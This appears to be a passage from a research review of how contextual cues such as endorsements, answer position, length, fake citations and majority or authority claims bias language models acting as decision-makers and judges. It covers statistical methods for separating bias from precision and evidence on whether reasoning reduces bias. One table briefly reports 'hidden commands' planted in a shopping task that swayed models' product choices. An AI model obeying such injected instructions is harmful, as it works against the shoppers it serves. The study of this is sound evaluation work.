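The largest effect came when GPT-4 Turbo rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, and a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. This effect is also the hardest to interpret because the two answers had differed mainly in clarity and coherence, so the rewrites may have made the better answer worse, as in the tests by Ye and colleagues. Some rewrites changed nearly every language model's choice and others changed almost none, and the prompt accounted for 90% of the variation.

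## Statistical models that estimate bias and ability together

Raw rates depend on both how strongly a cue influences a language model's choices and how precisely those choices follow quality. Two language models can therefore give an endorsement the same weight but lose very different amounts of accuracy. Statistical models can estimate the two properties separately, but only if the experiment includes the right comparisons.

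### Precision hides weak biases and exposes strong ones

Suppose a model chooses between Moreau and Lind, and Lind's file contains the CEO's recommendation. Let Δ be the quality gap between them, β the pull of the recommendation in the same units, and κ the precision of the model's choices. A simple logistic formula then gives

P(Moreau) = *σ*(κ(Δ − β)),

where *σ* again converts log-odds to a probability. Without the recommendation, β is zero. Moreau meets one more criterion than Lind, so Δ = 1, and β = 0.5 means that the recommendation counts for half a criterion. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the recommendation costs.

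| Precision κ | Accuracy without the cue | Loss if β = 0.5 | Loss if β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 10.9 | 35.4 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 13.5 | 77.0 |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 0.7 | 99.3 |

When the cue favoring Lind has less influence than Moreau's higher quality, a very precise model still picks Moreau nearly every time, so its choices show almost no bias. If the cue outweighs the difference in quality, the same precision makes the model pick Lind nearly every time. A precise model can therefore look more robust than a noisy one when the cue is weak and far less robust when it is strong, even if both models give each cue the same weight.

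Precision cancels out of a ratio. The log-odds of picking Moreau are κΔ without the recommendation and κ(Δ − β) with it, so

β / Δ = 1 − (log-odds with the cue) / (log-odds without it).

In the quality-gap test by Tang and colleagues, GPT-4o picked the best applicant 170 times and the target 26 times without an endorsement, and 147 and 53 times with it. The log-odds of picking the best applicant over the target fell from 1.88 to 1.02, so the endorsement counted for about 0.46 of a criterion. For Gemini 3 Pro, whose accuracy fell from 83.5% to 41.5% in the main test, it counted for about 1.2 criteria, assuming nearly all of the model's wrong picks were the target. These estimates are rough because they treat every job as equally hard. The method also works only if the model makes some errors without the cue. At κ = 10, a model errs about once in 22,000 choices, so 200 choices are too few to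 estimate its precision.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, fitted a similar formula to ten frontier models' answers on moral dilemmas. The models first rated each course of action on numerical scales. These ratings measured which action each model favored, and how strongly, without forcing a choice. Huang then estimated how far the form of a yes-or-no question shifts the choice and how sharply the choice changes near a tie. Dilemmas close to a tie provide most of the information, because a model with a firm view makes the same choice under either form of the question, however susceptible it is to this bias.

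A formula like this can separate two influences only if the questions vary them independently. Suppose a model answers "no" both when asked whether it approves of an action and when asked whether it opposes it. It may favor the word "no", the option printed second, or rejecting whatever the question proposes. Huang varied the wording, the printed order and the answer labels independently. On a scale where the largest possible bias has a size of 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of −0.91 in the usual comparison of the two questions. Of this, −0.70 came from the word "no" and −0.21 from the printed order.

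GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning scored only −0.08 in the usual comparison, so it looked almost unbiased. With neutral labels such as A and B, however, it had a bias of 0.42 towards affirming the proposition. In a yes-or-no question, affirming always means answering "yes", so a bias against the word can cancel a bias towards affirming.

### Telling options apart and leaning to one side

Signal detection theory also separates bias from ability, but without measuring the quality gap. It comes from perception experiments in which people decide whether they have noticed a faint signal. To apply it to a choice between two applicants, researchers put the cue on the better applicant in half of the tasks and on the worse one in the other half. The applicant with the cue is the target. *H* is the share of tasks with a better target in which the model picks the target, and *F* is the same share for tasks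 with a worse target.

The theory assumes that the model forms a noisy impression of the target's advantage and picks the target if that impression exceeds a threshold. Let *z*(*p*) be the point on a standard normal curve with a share *p* of the area below it. Then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½ (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)).

The first number, sensitivity, measures how well the model tells the better applicant from the worse one. The second, the criterion, measures how far the model leans to one side, and a negative value means the model leans towards the target. The table gives an invented example.

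| Condition | *H* | *F* | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the endorsement | 85% | 15% | 2.07 | 0.00 |
| With the endorsement | 95% | 35% | 2.03 | −0.63 |

The endorsement barely affects the model's ability to tell the applicants apart, but it clearly biases the model towards the endorsed one. Dividing the size of this bias by half of *d*′ gives the endorsement's effect as a share of the quality gap, here 0.62.

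Some researchers divide *d*′ by √2 in two-option tasks because the formula gives √2 times the value it would give for judging applicants one at a time. Comparing two applicants combines the noise from both impressions, which makes the spread √2 times as large. But the target is ahead by the quality gap in half of the tasks and behind by the same gap in the rest, so the two averages are twice as far apart as the applicants are. Dividing by √2 changes 2.07 and 2.03 to 1.47 and 1.44. The adjustment matters only for comparisons with one-at-a-time tests.

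A test that puts the cue only on worse options cannot separate *d*′ from *c*. In the example, it would show *F* rising from 15% to 35%. The endorsement could have caused that rise through the lean in the table, or by distracting the model without favoring anyone. If it only distracted the model, *H* would be 65%, *d*′ would be 0.77 and *c* would be zero. The benchmark by Tang and colleagues has this limitation, and so do the test questions in *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), where every cue points to a wrong answer.

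A one-sided test can miss much of a judge's bias, as new figures from Lukassen and colleagues show. When a fake citation was on the worse answer, Gemini 3.8 Flash changed 9 percentage points more verdicts than on a rerun. When it was on the better answer, the excess was 35 points. Gemini may lean against cited answers, as the decision models did. GPT-6.1 Sol's excess was about 30 points in both tests, so only the two-sided design shows that fake citations sway these judges about equally.

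Testing cues toward both right and wrong answers is not enough to separate bias from ability if the published results cover only accuracy. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), models answered 49.9% of multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompt contained neutral filler. Accuracy was 84.9% when an expert named the right answer and 30.0% when an expert named a wrong one. The gain of 35 percentage points exceeds the loss of 20, which might suggest that the expert influenced the models more when the expert was right.

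A pull of constant strength could explain both figures, though. If each question has four options and the models are equally likely to choose each wrong one without the expert, a pull that raises accuracy from 49.9% to 84.9% when it favors the correct option would lower accuracy to about 28% when it favors a wrong one. Calculating *d*′ and *c* would also require knowing how often the models picked the same wrong option without the expert, which the study does not report.

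### When sensitivity moves too

Several studies in 2026 applied signal detection to language models. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five models as reviewers of another model's restaurant recommendations. Each recommendation either met all of the user's criteria or broke exactly one, and the customer reviews in the prompt always revealed any violation. The researchers added an account of the checks the recommending model had supposedly made. For bad recommendations, the longest version of this account listed the broken criterion as verified.

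Here *H* is the share of bad recommendations that a reviewer rejected, and *F* is the share of good recommendations that it rejected. Across all five models, *H* was 99.3% without the account and 100% with the longest version. In the most affected model, *F* rose from 58% to 96%. The effect was mostly in the three open-weight models, and the two Claude Opus models barely changed. Chen and colleagues conclude that the account made reviewers more suspicious without making them worse at detecting errors.

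The first half of that conclusion is secure, but the second is only partly supported. The reviewers did not overlook visible errors, but *H* was already close to its maximum, so the data cannot show that *d*′ stayed the same. With 57 judgments per condition, the standard correction for extreme rates counts a perfect score as 99.1%. If the most affected model caught every error in every condition, its calculated *d*′ would have fallen from about 2.2 to 0.7.

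Harder questions avoid this ceiling, and grading them by difficulty provides more information. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 44 open models on whether using a tool was wise, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. A rule scored each action from −3 to +3 by how much closer it would bring the room to normal. The study then fitted a logistic curve to the share of "yes" answers at each score. The curve's slope measures sensitivity, like κ, and the score at which it crosses 50% measures the threshold, like β.

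Of the 21 models with a well-determined threshold, 18 answered "yes" less often than the rule warranted. Two versions of Mistral Small with the same 24 billion parameters had thresholds of +2.18 and −1.10, so size alone does not determine the threshold. Adding a fixed pattern to a model's activations and then training the original model to imitate the altered one shifted the threshold in four models without a significant change in sensitivity. Training on the correct answers changed both the threshold and sensitivity.

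These results support treating sensitivity and the criterion as separate properties, but they also cast doubt on the shape of the logistic curve. The models responded to whether a tool helped or harmed, but hardly at all to how much. None answered "yes" reliably more often at +3 than at +1. In 9 of the 21 models, the share of "yes" answers never reached 50%, so their thresholds are extrapolated from the fitted curve. Shopping agents also responded little to the size of a price difference, so researchers should check the curve at several quality gaps before relying on an estimate of β.

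A shift in the criterion can also be justified. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether a person or an AI had written German texts, and told them how common AI texts were. An ideal judge would change its log-odds by exactly as much as the stated odds imply, so only a change beyond that counts as bias. Base models, which have not been trained as assistants, changed theirs by less, and most of the assistants built from them changed theirs by more. Training as an assistant also lowered *d*′ by 0.34 on average in this task. Some models even rated human texts as more AI-like than AI texts, which a shift in the criterion cannot explain because it affects both kinds of text equally.

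Another weakness of the formulas is that they assume impressions vary equally in both kinds of task. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this assumption on three small models that answered factual questions in 168,000 trials. In all 42 conditions, the models' confidence varied more for right answers than for wrong ones, and the spread for wrong answers was often about 0.6 times the spread for right ones. At that ratio, lowering the threshold by 0.63 lowers the calculated *d*′ by 0.25, even though the model's ability hasn't changed. The assumption is safer for choices between two applicants, because both kinds of task use the same pairs and the impressions are mirror images of each other.

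Raising the temperature shifted the criterion and also improved the separation between confidence in right and wrong answers, although the share of right answers fell. Cacioli had expected only the criterion to shift. A higher temperature changes which answers the model gives, so comparisons between conditions should use the same temperature.

### Adding position and other features to a ranking

A judge that compares many answers needs a method that covers all of them at once. The usual choice is a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a quality score and sets the log-odds of a verdict equal to the difference between two scores. Researchers can add terms for position and for a feature such as length:

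log-odds(*a* beats *b*) = *q*ₐ − *q*_b + *w*(*x*ₐ − *x*_b) + γ.

Here *a* is the answer shown first, *q* is an answer's quality, *x* measures the feature, *w* is that feature's effect on the choice, and γ is the advantage of being shown first.

*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) fits a model of this kind to GPT-4's verdicts and reports estimates of −0.165 for the first position, 0.163 for length and 0.411 for answers from GPT-4's own developer. Separately, these effects would change an even chance of winning to 46%, 54% and 60% respectively. The published interval for the position effect runs from −0.253 to +0.076, but the upper limit is probably a misprint for −0.076, because that would put the estimate in the middle of the interval. Correcting for all three biases reversed the order of about one in ten pairs of models.

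The position term is the easiest to estimate, because researchers can swap the answers. Verdicts in a single order give only the sum of the preference and the position effect. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that judging a pair in both orders separates the two, provided that position adds the same amount to every answer. The preference is then the average of an answer's log-odds over the two orders, and the position effect is half the difference.

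They also prove that forced choices cannot reveal ties. A 60–40 split is equally consistent with a judge that never sees two answers as equal and one that would declare a tie 90% of the time if allowed. Researchers can distinguish these cases only by letting the judge declare a tie.

### When verdicts cannot separate bias from quality

Bias from a feature that stays with an answer is much harder to estimate than position bias. Suppose Lind's file always contains the CEO's line, and Lind's win rate implies an apparent strength of 2. Lind may have a quality of 2 and gain nothing from the line, or a quality of 1 and gain 1 from it. Both explanations predict the same results against every rival, so more verdicts cannot show which is right.

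Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove this in general. For any number δ, add δ*x* to every answer's quality and subtract δ from the feature's pull:

*q*′ = *q* + δ*x* and *w*′ = *w* − δ.

The changes cancel, so every predicted verdict stays the same. The researchers checked the proof on 48 sets of real verdicts. The model fitted the data equally well, to four decimal places, whatever value of *w* they imposed. This was still true with 26 times as many comparisons.

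Software still produces an estimate in this situation because researchers usually add a prior, an assumption that favors small values. This amounts to assuming that quality is unrelated to the feature. Where that is true, the correction works well. Xu and colleagues built sets of 30 answers in which wordiness was independent of the number of correct statements, and asked 15 judges to find the best five. Correcting for wordiness raised the share of those five that Llama 3.1 8B found from 50% to 82%, and four other cheap judges improved by 20 to 27 points. Most frontier judges found all five without the correction.

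The correction is harmful when quality does depend on the feature. In the SummEval dataset, people tend to rate longer summaries higher, and the share of top summaries found fell from 52% to 43% after the correction for length. Researchers cannot tell from verdicts alone which situation applies, so they need one of two kinds of extra data.

- **Paired versions.** Researchers present the same content with and without the feature and require both versions to have the same quality score. The difference between them then reveals *w*. With 40 pairs, the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, varied by 172.7 across the values of *w* tested, where a difference of about 2 is normally enough to reject a value.
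- **Trusted labels.** Researchers collect some reliable verdicts and apply the correction only if it agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected scores do. With ten or more labels, this rule never approved a harmful correction in 6,000 trials. It was cautious, though, and even 40 labels led it to approve a helpful correction only 59% of the time.

The clean and cued conditions are paired versions in this sense, since the same résumé appears with and without the CEO's line. Comparing them shows how the line affects the verdict, but calling the whole effect bias still assumes that the line leaves quality unchanged.

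The proof also raises a doubt about the estimate of 0.411 for answers from GPT-4's own developer. If GPT-4 is the only judge, a given model shares its developer with the judge in every comparison or in none, so the estimate depends on the prior. The published corrections are also puzzling because they raise the scores of models from the judge's own developer, although removing favoritism should lower them. The estimate for length is more secure because a single model's answers vary in length, but it still depends on the assumption that longer answers are not better.

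### Models for answers to multiple-choice tests

Exam designers use item response theory to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions together. In Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, a version for language models covers every option, including the wrong ones. For option *k* of question *i*, language model *j* has the score

*s*ⱼ(*a*ᵢₖθⱼ + *c*ᵢₖ + δⱼₖ),

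and options with higher scores get higher probabilities. Here θ is the model's ability, *a* measures how an option's appeal changes with ability, and *c* is the option's basic appeal. The last term, δ, is the model's preference for a position such as A or B. The multiplier *s* is the sharpness of the model's choices, so it plays the part of κ. On questions that are hard for a model, the formula moves gradually towards that model's own pattern of guessing.

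The researchers fitted the statistical model to answers from 189 language models on 31,554 questions. It was 83.95% accurate at predicting whether held-out answers were right, compared with 82.32% for the best standard method that uses only right and wrong. Its ability estimates correlated at 0.92 with a ranking based on people's preferences. The formula has no term for a cue, but one could be added in the same way as the term for position.

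Fei and colleagues estimated position preferences statistically to avoid presenting every question in several orders. If every language model favored option A by the same amount, however, most of the formula could not separate that preference from the basic appeal of the options printed as A. The estimates are therefore better evidence of how models differ in position bias than of how much bias they share. The same would be true for a cue that always appeared on the same options.

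### Position, precision and risk in portfolio choices

Buchanan and Foster estimated position, precision and preference together in their study of investment portfolios. Each portfolio has an expected return μ, in percent, and a standard deviation that measures its risk. Let *R* be the square of the expected return plus the square of the standard deviation. The log-odds of choosing portfolio A, the first in the list, are

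α + κ[(μ_A − μ_B) − *r*(*R*_A − *R*_B)],

where α is the pull of the first position, κ is precision and *r* is aversion to risk. For open-weight models, the researchers read the log-odds directly from the scores that the model computes for "A" and "B". They showed every pair in both orders and used half the difference in log-odds to remove α before estimating κ and *r*.

All 12 models in the study were risk-averse. The table gives the estimates for the seven open-weight models. Dividing α by κ converts the position effect into an equivalent expected return, in percentage points a year.

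| Model | α | κ | α / κ | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 1.38 | 0.63 | 2.2 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 0.25 | 2.9 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.16 | 3.6 | 0.005 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.10 | 3.9 | 0.011 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.30 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 0.003 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 0.04 | 4.5 | 0.009 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.57 | 1.48 | −0.4 | 0.004 |

Qwen 3 14B has the largest position bias as measured by α, and Llama 3.1 8B has the smallest. But Llama's choices respond very weakly to return, so listing an option first affects them as much as raising its return by 4.5 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for Qwen. A comparison without an estimate of precision would have ranked these two models in the wrong order on this second measure.

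These estimates have small standard errors, but they vary with the choice of portfolio pairs and the wording of the prompt. The researchers had chosen pairs that would make the estimates precise. When they drew pairs at random instead, α for Qwen 3 8B changed from 0.30 to about −0.99. A single position term averages over the pairs in the test, so its sign can depend on which pairs are used. Presenting the options in a compact format reduced the estimate of Llama 3.1 8B's risk aversion from 0.009 to 0.0002, close to indifference to risk.

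The formula also implies that adding a third option worse than the first two should not change the odds between them. On an index where 1 means no change, the 12 models scored between 0.12 and 0.92. Estimates from pairs may therefore not carry over to longer lists, which is a problem for tests with five applicants or eight products.

Buchanan and Foster tested whether the method can recover a known preference by training Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen level of risk aversion. With targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045, they estimated 0.000087 and 0.00456. Both targets are more than three published standard errors from the estimates, although Buchanan and Foster state that both lie within the 95% confidence intervals. The estimates are still close to the targets, differing by 13% and 1%. The training also aimed to remove position bias, and α fell to almost zero in the model with the lower target.

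Four of the models also answered after writing out their reasoning. The table compares the estimates without and with it.

| Model | α | κ | α / κ | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 → 2.63 | 0.04 → 0.18 | 4.5 → 14.4 | 0.009 → 0.005 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 → 1.52 | 0.10 → 0.24 | 3.9 → 6.4 | 0.011 → 0.006 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 → 2.13 | 0.25 → 0.26 | 2.9 → 8.2 | 0.008 → 0.010 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.30 → −1.14 | 0.31 → 0.61 | 1.0 → −1.9 | 0.003 → 0.004 |

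Precision rose in all four models, though only slightly in Gemma. The position effect grew even more, and in Qwen it switched to favoring the second option. Higher precision alone would have left α / κ unchanged, so the written reasoning did more than sharpen the same preferences. The study gives no standard errors for the new position estimates, and all four models are small. The final answer may also follow whichever option the model has just favored in its written reasoning, in which case α and κ would partly measure how consistently the answer matches that reasoning.

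## Whether more reasoning reduces the bias

If weak reasoning were the only cause of contextual bias, models that reason more should show less of it. Reasoning might help a model identify the better option or identify a cue as irrelevant. It might also give the model more chances to use the cue in its argument. In the small models that Buchanan and Foster tested, written reasoning made choices more precise but increased the effect of position.

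### Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, compared two reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families: DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and R1-70b with Llama 3.3 70B. DeepSeek made R1-70b by training the Llama model to reason like R1. The models judged pairs of answers from four collections of human preferences and answered multiple-choice questions in four subjects. The cue was either a claim that most people favored a wrong answer or a statement that gave a wrong answer false authority. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

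| Model | Preferences, false majority | Facts, false majority | Facts, false authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (ordinary) | −32.5 | −3.3 | −22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | −20.5 | −2.3 | −11.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (ordinary) | −36.5 | +0.5 | −13.8 |
| R1-70b (reasoning) | −27.8 | −3.0 | −19.8 |
| GPT-4o (ordinary) | −7.3 | −1.0 | −6.5 |

Under the false majority, the reasoning model lost less accuracy than its non-reasoning counterpart in seven of the eight comparisons on preferences. On one preference collection, R1 fell from 73% to 37%, while V3 fell from 70% to 25%. Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning gives no protection against such pressure, but their figures suggest it gives some. GPT-4o lost far less accuracy than either reasoning model, so differences between model families mattered more than reasoning did.

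They also conclude that reasoning models are more robust on factual questions. With the false majority present, R1 answered 82% of the maths questions correctly and V3 answered 54%. But R1 was also far ahead without it, at 92% to 56%, so the gap reflects ability. The false majority had little effect on most factual answers, though the published figures may contain a copying error, since each reasoning model has identical results for history and psychology. False authority had a larger effect, but the two model pairs gave opposite results. R1 lost half as much accuracy as V3, while R1-70b lost more than Llama.

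The study lists a preference for later answers as a weakness of reasoning models, but V3 showed this preference more strongly than R1. On average, V3's accuracy on preferences was 34.5 points higher when the better answer came second, compared with 11.0 points higher for R1.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* attributes lower bias in judges to strong reasoning, but it did not compare matched models. When a cue appeared, R1 changed 11.8% of its correct verdicts to wrong ones, OpenAI's o4-mini changed 12.3%, and Kimi K2, a strong model without built-in reasoning, changed 12.4%. The models with much higher rates were older or smaller, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo at 35.2%. Counting changes from wrong to right as well puts Kimi ahead of R1. Across 4,504 comparisons, R1 made 444 changes from right to wrong and 222 from wrong to right, which lowered its accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. Kimi made 437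 and 340, which lowered its accuracy by 2.2 points. Some of Kimi's changes probably came from swapping the two answers, which can correct a verdict as well as make it wrong.

Tang and colleagues repeated their three tasks with Qwen2.5-14B and DeepSeek-14B, a counterpart trained to reason by imitating a stronger model's answers (distillation). The table shows accuracy without cues and with some of them.

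| Task and cue | Qwen2.5-14B (ordinary) | DeepSeek-14B (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Papers: prestigious backing | 78.0% → 51.0% | 77.0% → 56.0% |
| Papers: popularity | 72.0% → 62.0% | 65.0% → 63.0% |
| Products: popularity | 82.5% → 66.5% | 87.5% → 66.5% |
| Products: hidden command | 89.5% → 8.5% | 91.0% → 45.0% |
| Applicants: endorsement | 71.3% → 68.0% | 81.3% → 68.7% |
| Applicants: unrelated remark | 56.0% → 46.7% | 73.3% → 60.0% |

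Without a cue, the reasoning model was more accurate than the ordinary model in 13 of the 16 tests. Adding the cue reduced its accuracy less than the ordinary model's in seven tests, more in eight, and equally in one. In the hiring task, its ten-point lead almost vanished when a weaker applicant had an endorsement. Its clearest advantage was in resisting hidden commands in the shop task, but those tests are a doubtful measure of contextual bias. Without those tests, the reasoning model lost an average of 5.5 points and the ordinary model lost 3.9. That difference is too small to mean much, since chance alone could produce a 6-point difference between two such losses in the hiring task, which had about 150 jobs.

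### The same model with thinking on and off

Some models have a thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before they answer. Comparing the same model with this mode on and off isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing two models, because the model's parameters stay the same.

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) measured how often Qwen3 4B's verdicts on about 1,000 pairs of answers stayed the same after a change to the prompt.

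| Change to the prompt | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Answers swapped | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Claim that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Label such as "ChatGPT" or "Human Expert" | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Note about the assistant's social group | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Random remark about volunteering | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Worse answer made longer | 73.9% | 83.5% |

Thinking improved the average for every type of change, although three of the 22 results for individual question categories got slightly worse. This is the strongest result in favor of reasoning, but the figures do not separate bias from decision noise. The random remark gives a rough idea of the noise. With thinking off, the majority claim changed 2.6 percentage points more verdicts than the remark did, compared with 2.0 points more with thinking on. Most of the improvement therefore applied to any added sentence,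 as it would if thinking had made the verdicts steadier. The two modes also used different sampling settings, including a slightly lower temperature for thinking.

*BiasTrace* (2026) also reports that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave fewer biased answers about social groups at medium reasoning effort than at low effort. At least half of the low-effort answers contained no reasoning, and the medium-effort answers averaged only 86 tokens, so this is closer to a comparison of some reasoning with none.

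### Asking for more reasoning

In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tried to vary the amount of reasoning directly. The study used 30 short management scenarios, five for each of six biases known from psychology, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts an estimate towards it. Each scenario had one version with the manipulation and one without, and the models answered on a scale of 7 or 11 numbered options. Seven models from four families answered each version ten times per setting, for 12,350 calls.

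The bias score compares the average answers to the two versions:

*s* = *k* (μ_T − μ_C) / (*n* − 1).

Here μ_T is the average answer with the manipulation, μ_C is the average without it, and *n* is the number of options. *k* is +1 or −1, chosen so that *s* is positive when the answer moves in the direction psychologists expect in people. If a high number in the scenario raises a model's average answer from 5.0 to 6.6 on an 11-point scale, and *k* = 1, the score is 1.6 / 10 = 0.16.

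Kraishan requested a maximum of 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 reasoning tokens and recorded how many each model used. The average numbers used differ greatly from the requested maximums.

| Model | Maximum 0 | Maximum 1,024 | Maximum 4,096 | Maximum 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,188 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
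| Qwen3 | 1,074 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

Claude stayed within the reasoning limits but never came near the higher ones. GPT-5.1's reasoning was equally short at every setting above zero. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoned even when the maximum was zero, so Kraishan compared them with ordinary models from the same families. Recording only the requested amounts would have suggested an eightfold increase in reasoning that did not occur.

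Kraishan therefore related bias to the tokens each model actually used, and found no reliable decline in any model. Reasoning models' absolute bias scores were 0.031 higher than their counterparts' (95% interval −0.010 to +0.074). The counterparts in three of the families scored between 0.24 and 0.29, so even the lower end of the interval would be a reduction of only about 4%. This is fairly strong evidence against a large benefit on these scenarios, at least up to the few thousand tokens the models used.

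The study used only five scenarios per bias, so it cannot show much about any single one. The models moved reliably in the human direction only for anchoring, with an average score of 0.163, and reliably in the opposite direction only for framing. The largest average, −0.586, was for loss aversion, people's tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. Kraishan notes that a model that simply maximized expected value would produce this reversal. If this explains the result, the two versions differed in something relevant, and good reasoning should preserve the shift. The overall average would then be a questionable measure of bias. Anchoring is a clearer case, and it persisted even when the models reasoned at greatest length.

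Longer reasoning is sometimes associated with worse answers. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) sorted five answers to each question by length. When the prompt contained misleading material, the longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark. Without that material, they were more accurate on some benchmarks and less accurate on others. The researchers did not assign the lengths, so a model may have written more because its reasoning had already gone wrong. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) also found that accuracy can fall as reasoning gets longer. Because its tasks were designed to reveal such failures, the study shows that the problem exists but gives little idea of how common it is.

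### Cues that deserve some weight

Two experiments from September 2026 seem to show that reasoning makes shopping models more suggestible, but their cues were not clearly irrelevant.

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 models choose between a standard and a premium version of a product. The prompt suggested buying either for pleasure or for a practical purpose. For example, it described the product as a treat after a small reward, or as an ordinary purchase with no special reason. On average, models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the prompt suggested pleasure. Thinking mode did not reduce this effect in any of four Qwen3 models, and significantly increased it in the 8B and 14B versions. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, both tested with medium reasoning, showed a larger effect on average than Qwen3 32B.

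Most of these cues change what the shopper is asking for. A shopper who wants a treat, for example, has a reason to pay more, and a model that reasons well should take such cues into account. The cue closest to irrelevant was whether the money came from a gift card or a checking account, because the shopper kept any unspent balance either way. It had the smallest effect, raising the share of premium choices by 36%, compared with 248% for the treat. Although the results are good evidence that reasoning does not make models ignore context, they are weak evidence that it fails to remove bias.

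The same problem affects the grocery experiment in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, in which 3,600 agents made 21,600 choices. The researchers tested six models with reasoning off and with reasoning at high effort. High effort lowered the share of agents that kept a preselected product from 92% to 86%, but raised the share that chose a product labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction from 96% to 98%. The researchers conclude that reasoning only changes which nudges work on agents, without making them more robust.

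It fits the data at least as well to say that high effort moved the agents in a reasonable direction on both cues. A preselected box contains almost no information about a product, but customer satisfaction is evidence of quality. When two products are otherwise similar, it is sensible to always choose the one with happier customers. Because neither product was the best option, the experiment cannot show whether the agents would also have chosen a worse product because of its label.

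Individual models differed widely from the averages. In Gemini 3.5 Flash, high effort cut acceptance of the preselected product from 84% to 48%, roughly the rate expected by chance. In GPT-5.4 mini, it raised choices of the product with the satisfaction label from 91% to 99%. Larger models accounted for most of the resistance to preselection, and smaller models for most of the increased response to the satisfaction label. Many of the larger models already chose the product with that label almost every time without reasoning, so their rates could not rise much.

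### Newer judges

Those grocery agents, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, are among the newest models tested with both more and less reasoning. Lukassen and colleagues tested newer ones, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but didn't vary how much they reasoned. Every language model in that study wrote a short explanation before its verdict, while the decision models wrote nothing.

The closest to a matched comparison is between Qwen3.8 27B and two decision models built on it, Perplexity Decider and Clef. A claim that most people preferred the worse answer changed 6% of Qwen's verdicts, beyond those that changed on a rerun, and 26% and 27% of the decision models' verdicts. Writing an explanation may have made Qwen less susceptible to the claim, but the developers had also retrained the decision models and changed how they give answers, so the cause is uncertain.

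Any such protection does not cover every cue. None of the five language models from 2026 met the study's threshold for bias from majority claims, compared with five of the eight decision models. Fake citations on the better answer affected the two groups about equally, as did emotional tone. But all five language models penalized the better answer when it contained padding, compared with three of the decision models.

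### Why the results differ

The type of task explains some of the disagreement. Reasoning helps most when a model can use it to check the answer, as the effect of false authority on DeepSeek's two models shows. The table gives the drop in the log-odds of a right answer, so that models with different clean accuracy can be compared more fairly.

| Subject | Clean accuracy, V3 and R1 | Drop in log-odds, V3 | Drop in log-odds, R1 |
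|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 60% and 94% | 1.11 | 0.44 |
| Chemistry | 51% and 91% | 1.43 | 1.05 |
| History | 67% and 69% | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Psychology | 78% and 82% | 0.60 | 0.67 |

In history and psychology, reasoning barely improved R1's clean accuracy, and false authority affected R1 as much as it did V3. In maths and chemistry, where R1 could work out far more of the answers, false authority also swayed it less. Reasoning can help less with judging which answer people prefer, because there is less to work out.

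A cue's effect on accuracy also depends on the quality gap between the options. The same pull lowers accuracy only slightly when a model finds the best option nearly every time, so better reasoning can hide a bias that has not changed. This could explain part of the benefit that Jayarao and colleagues found. Thinking raised their model's clean accuracy from 77% to 96% on reasoning questions, the category where its verdicts also became much steadier when the answers swapped places. The small quality gap in Tang's tasks leaves less room for this effect, and the reasoning model had no clear advantage on them.

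The effect of thinking has no simple relationship to model size. In the consumer-choice experiment, thinking increased the effect of context in the two middle-sized Qwen models but not in the smallest or the largest.

Many comparisons also change more than the reasoning. R1 and V3 differ in their training, as do the two 14B models. In the consumer-choice experiment, the Qwen models ran at temperature 0 without thinking and at 0.6 with it. Kraishan's tests of Claude and GPT-5.1 use the same parameters in both conditions, so training doesn't differ, but GPT-5.1 added fewer than 120 tokens of reasoning on average.

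### Warning the model about bias

Warning a model to beware of endorsements is another way to test whether its biased choice comes from a lack of ability. The warning may be enough to correct GPT-4o's choice of Lind if the model can identify Moreau as the better option, but it should not help much if the model cannot.

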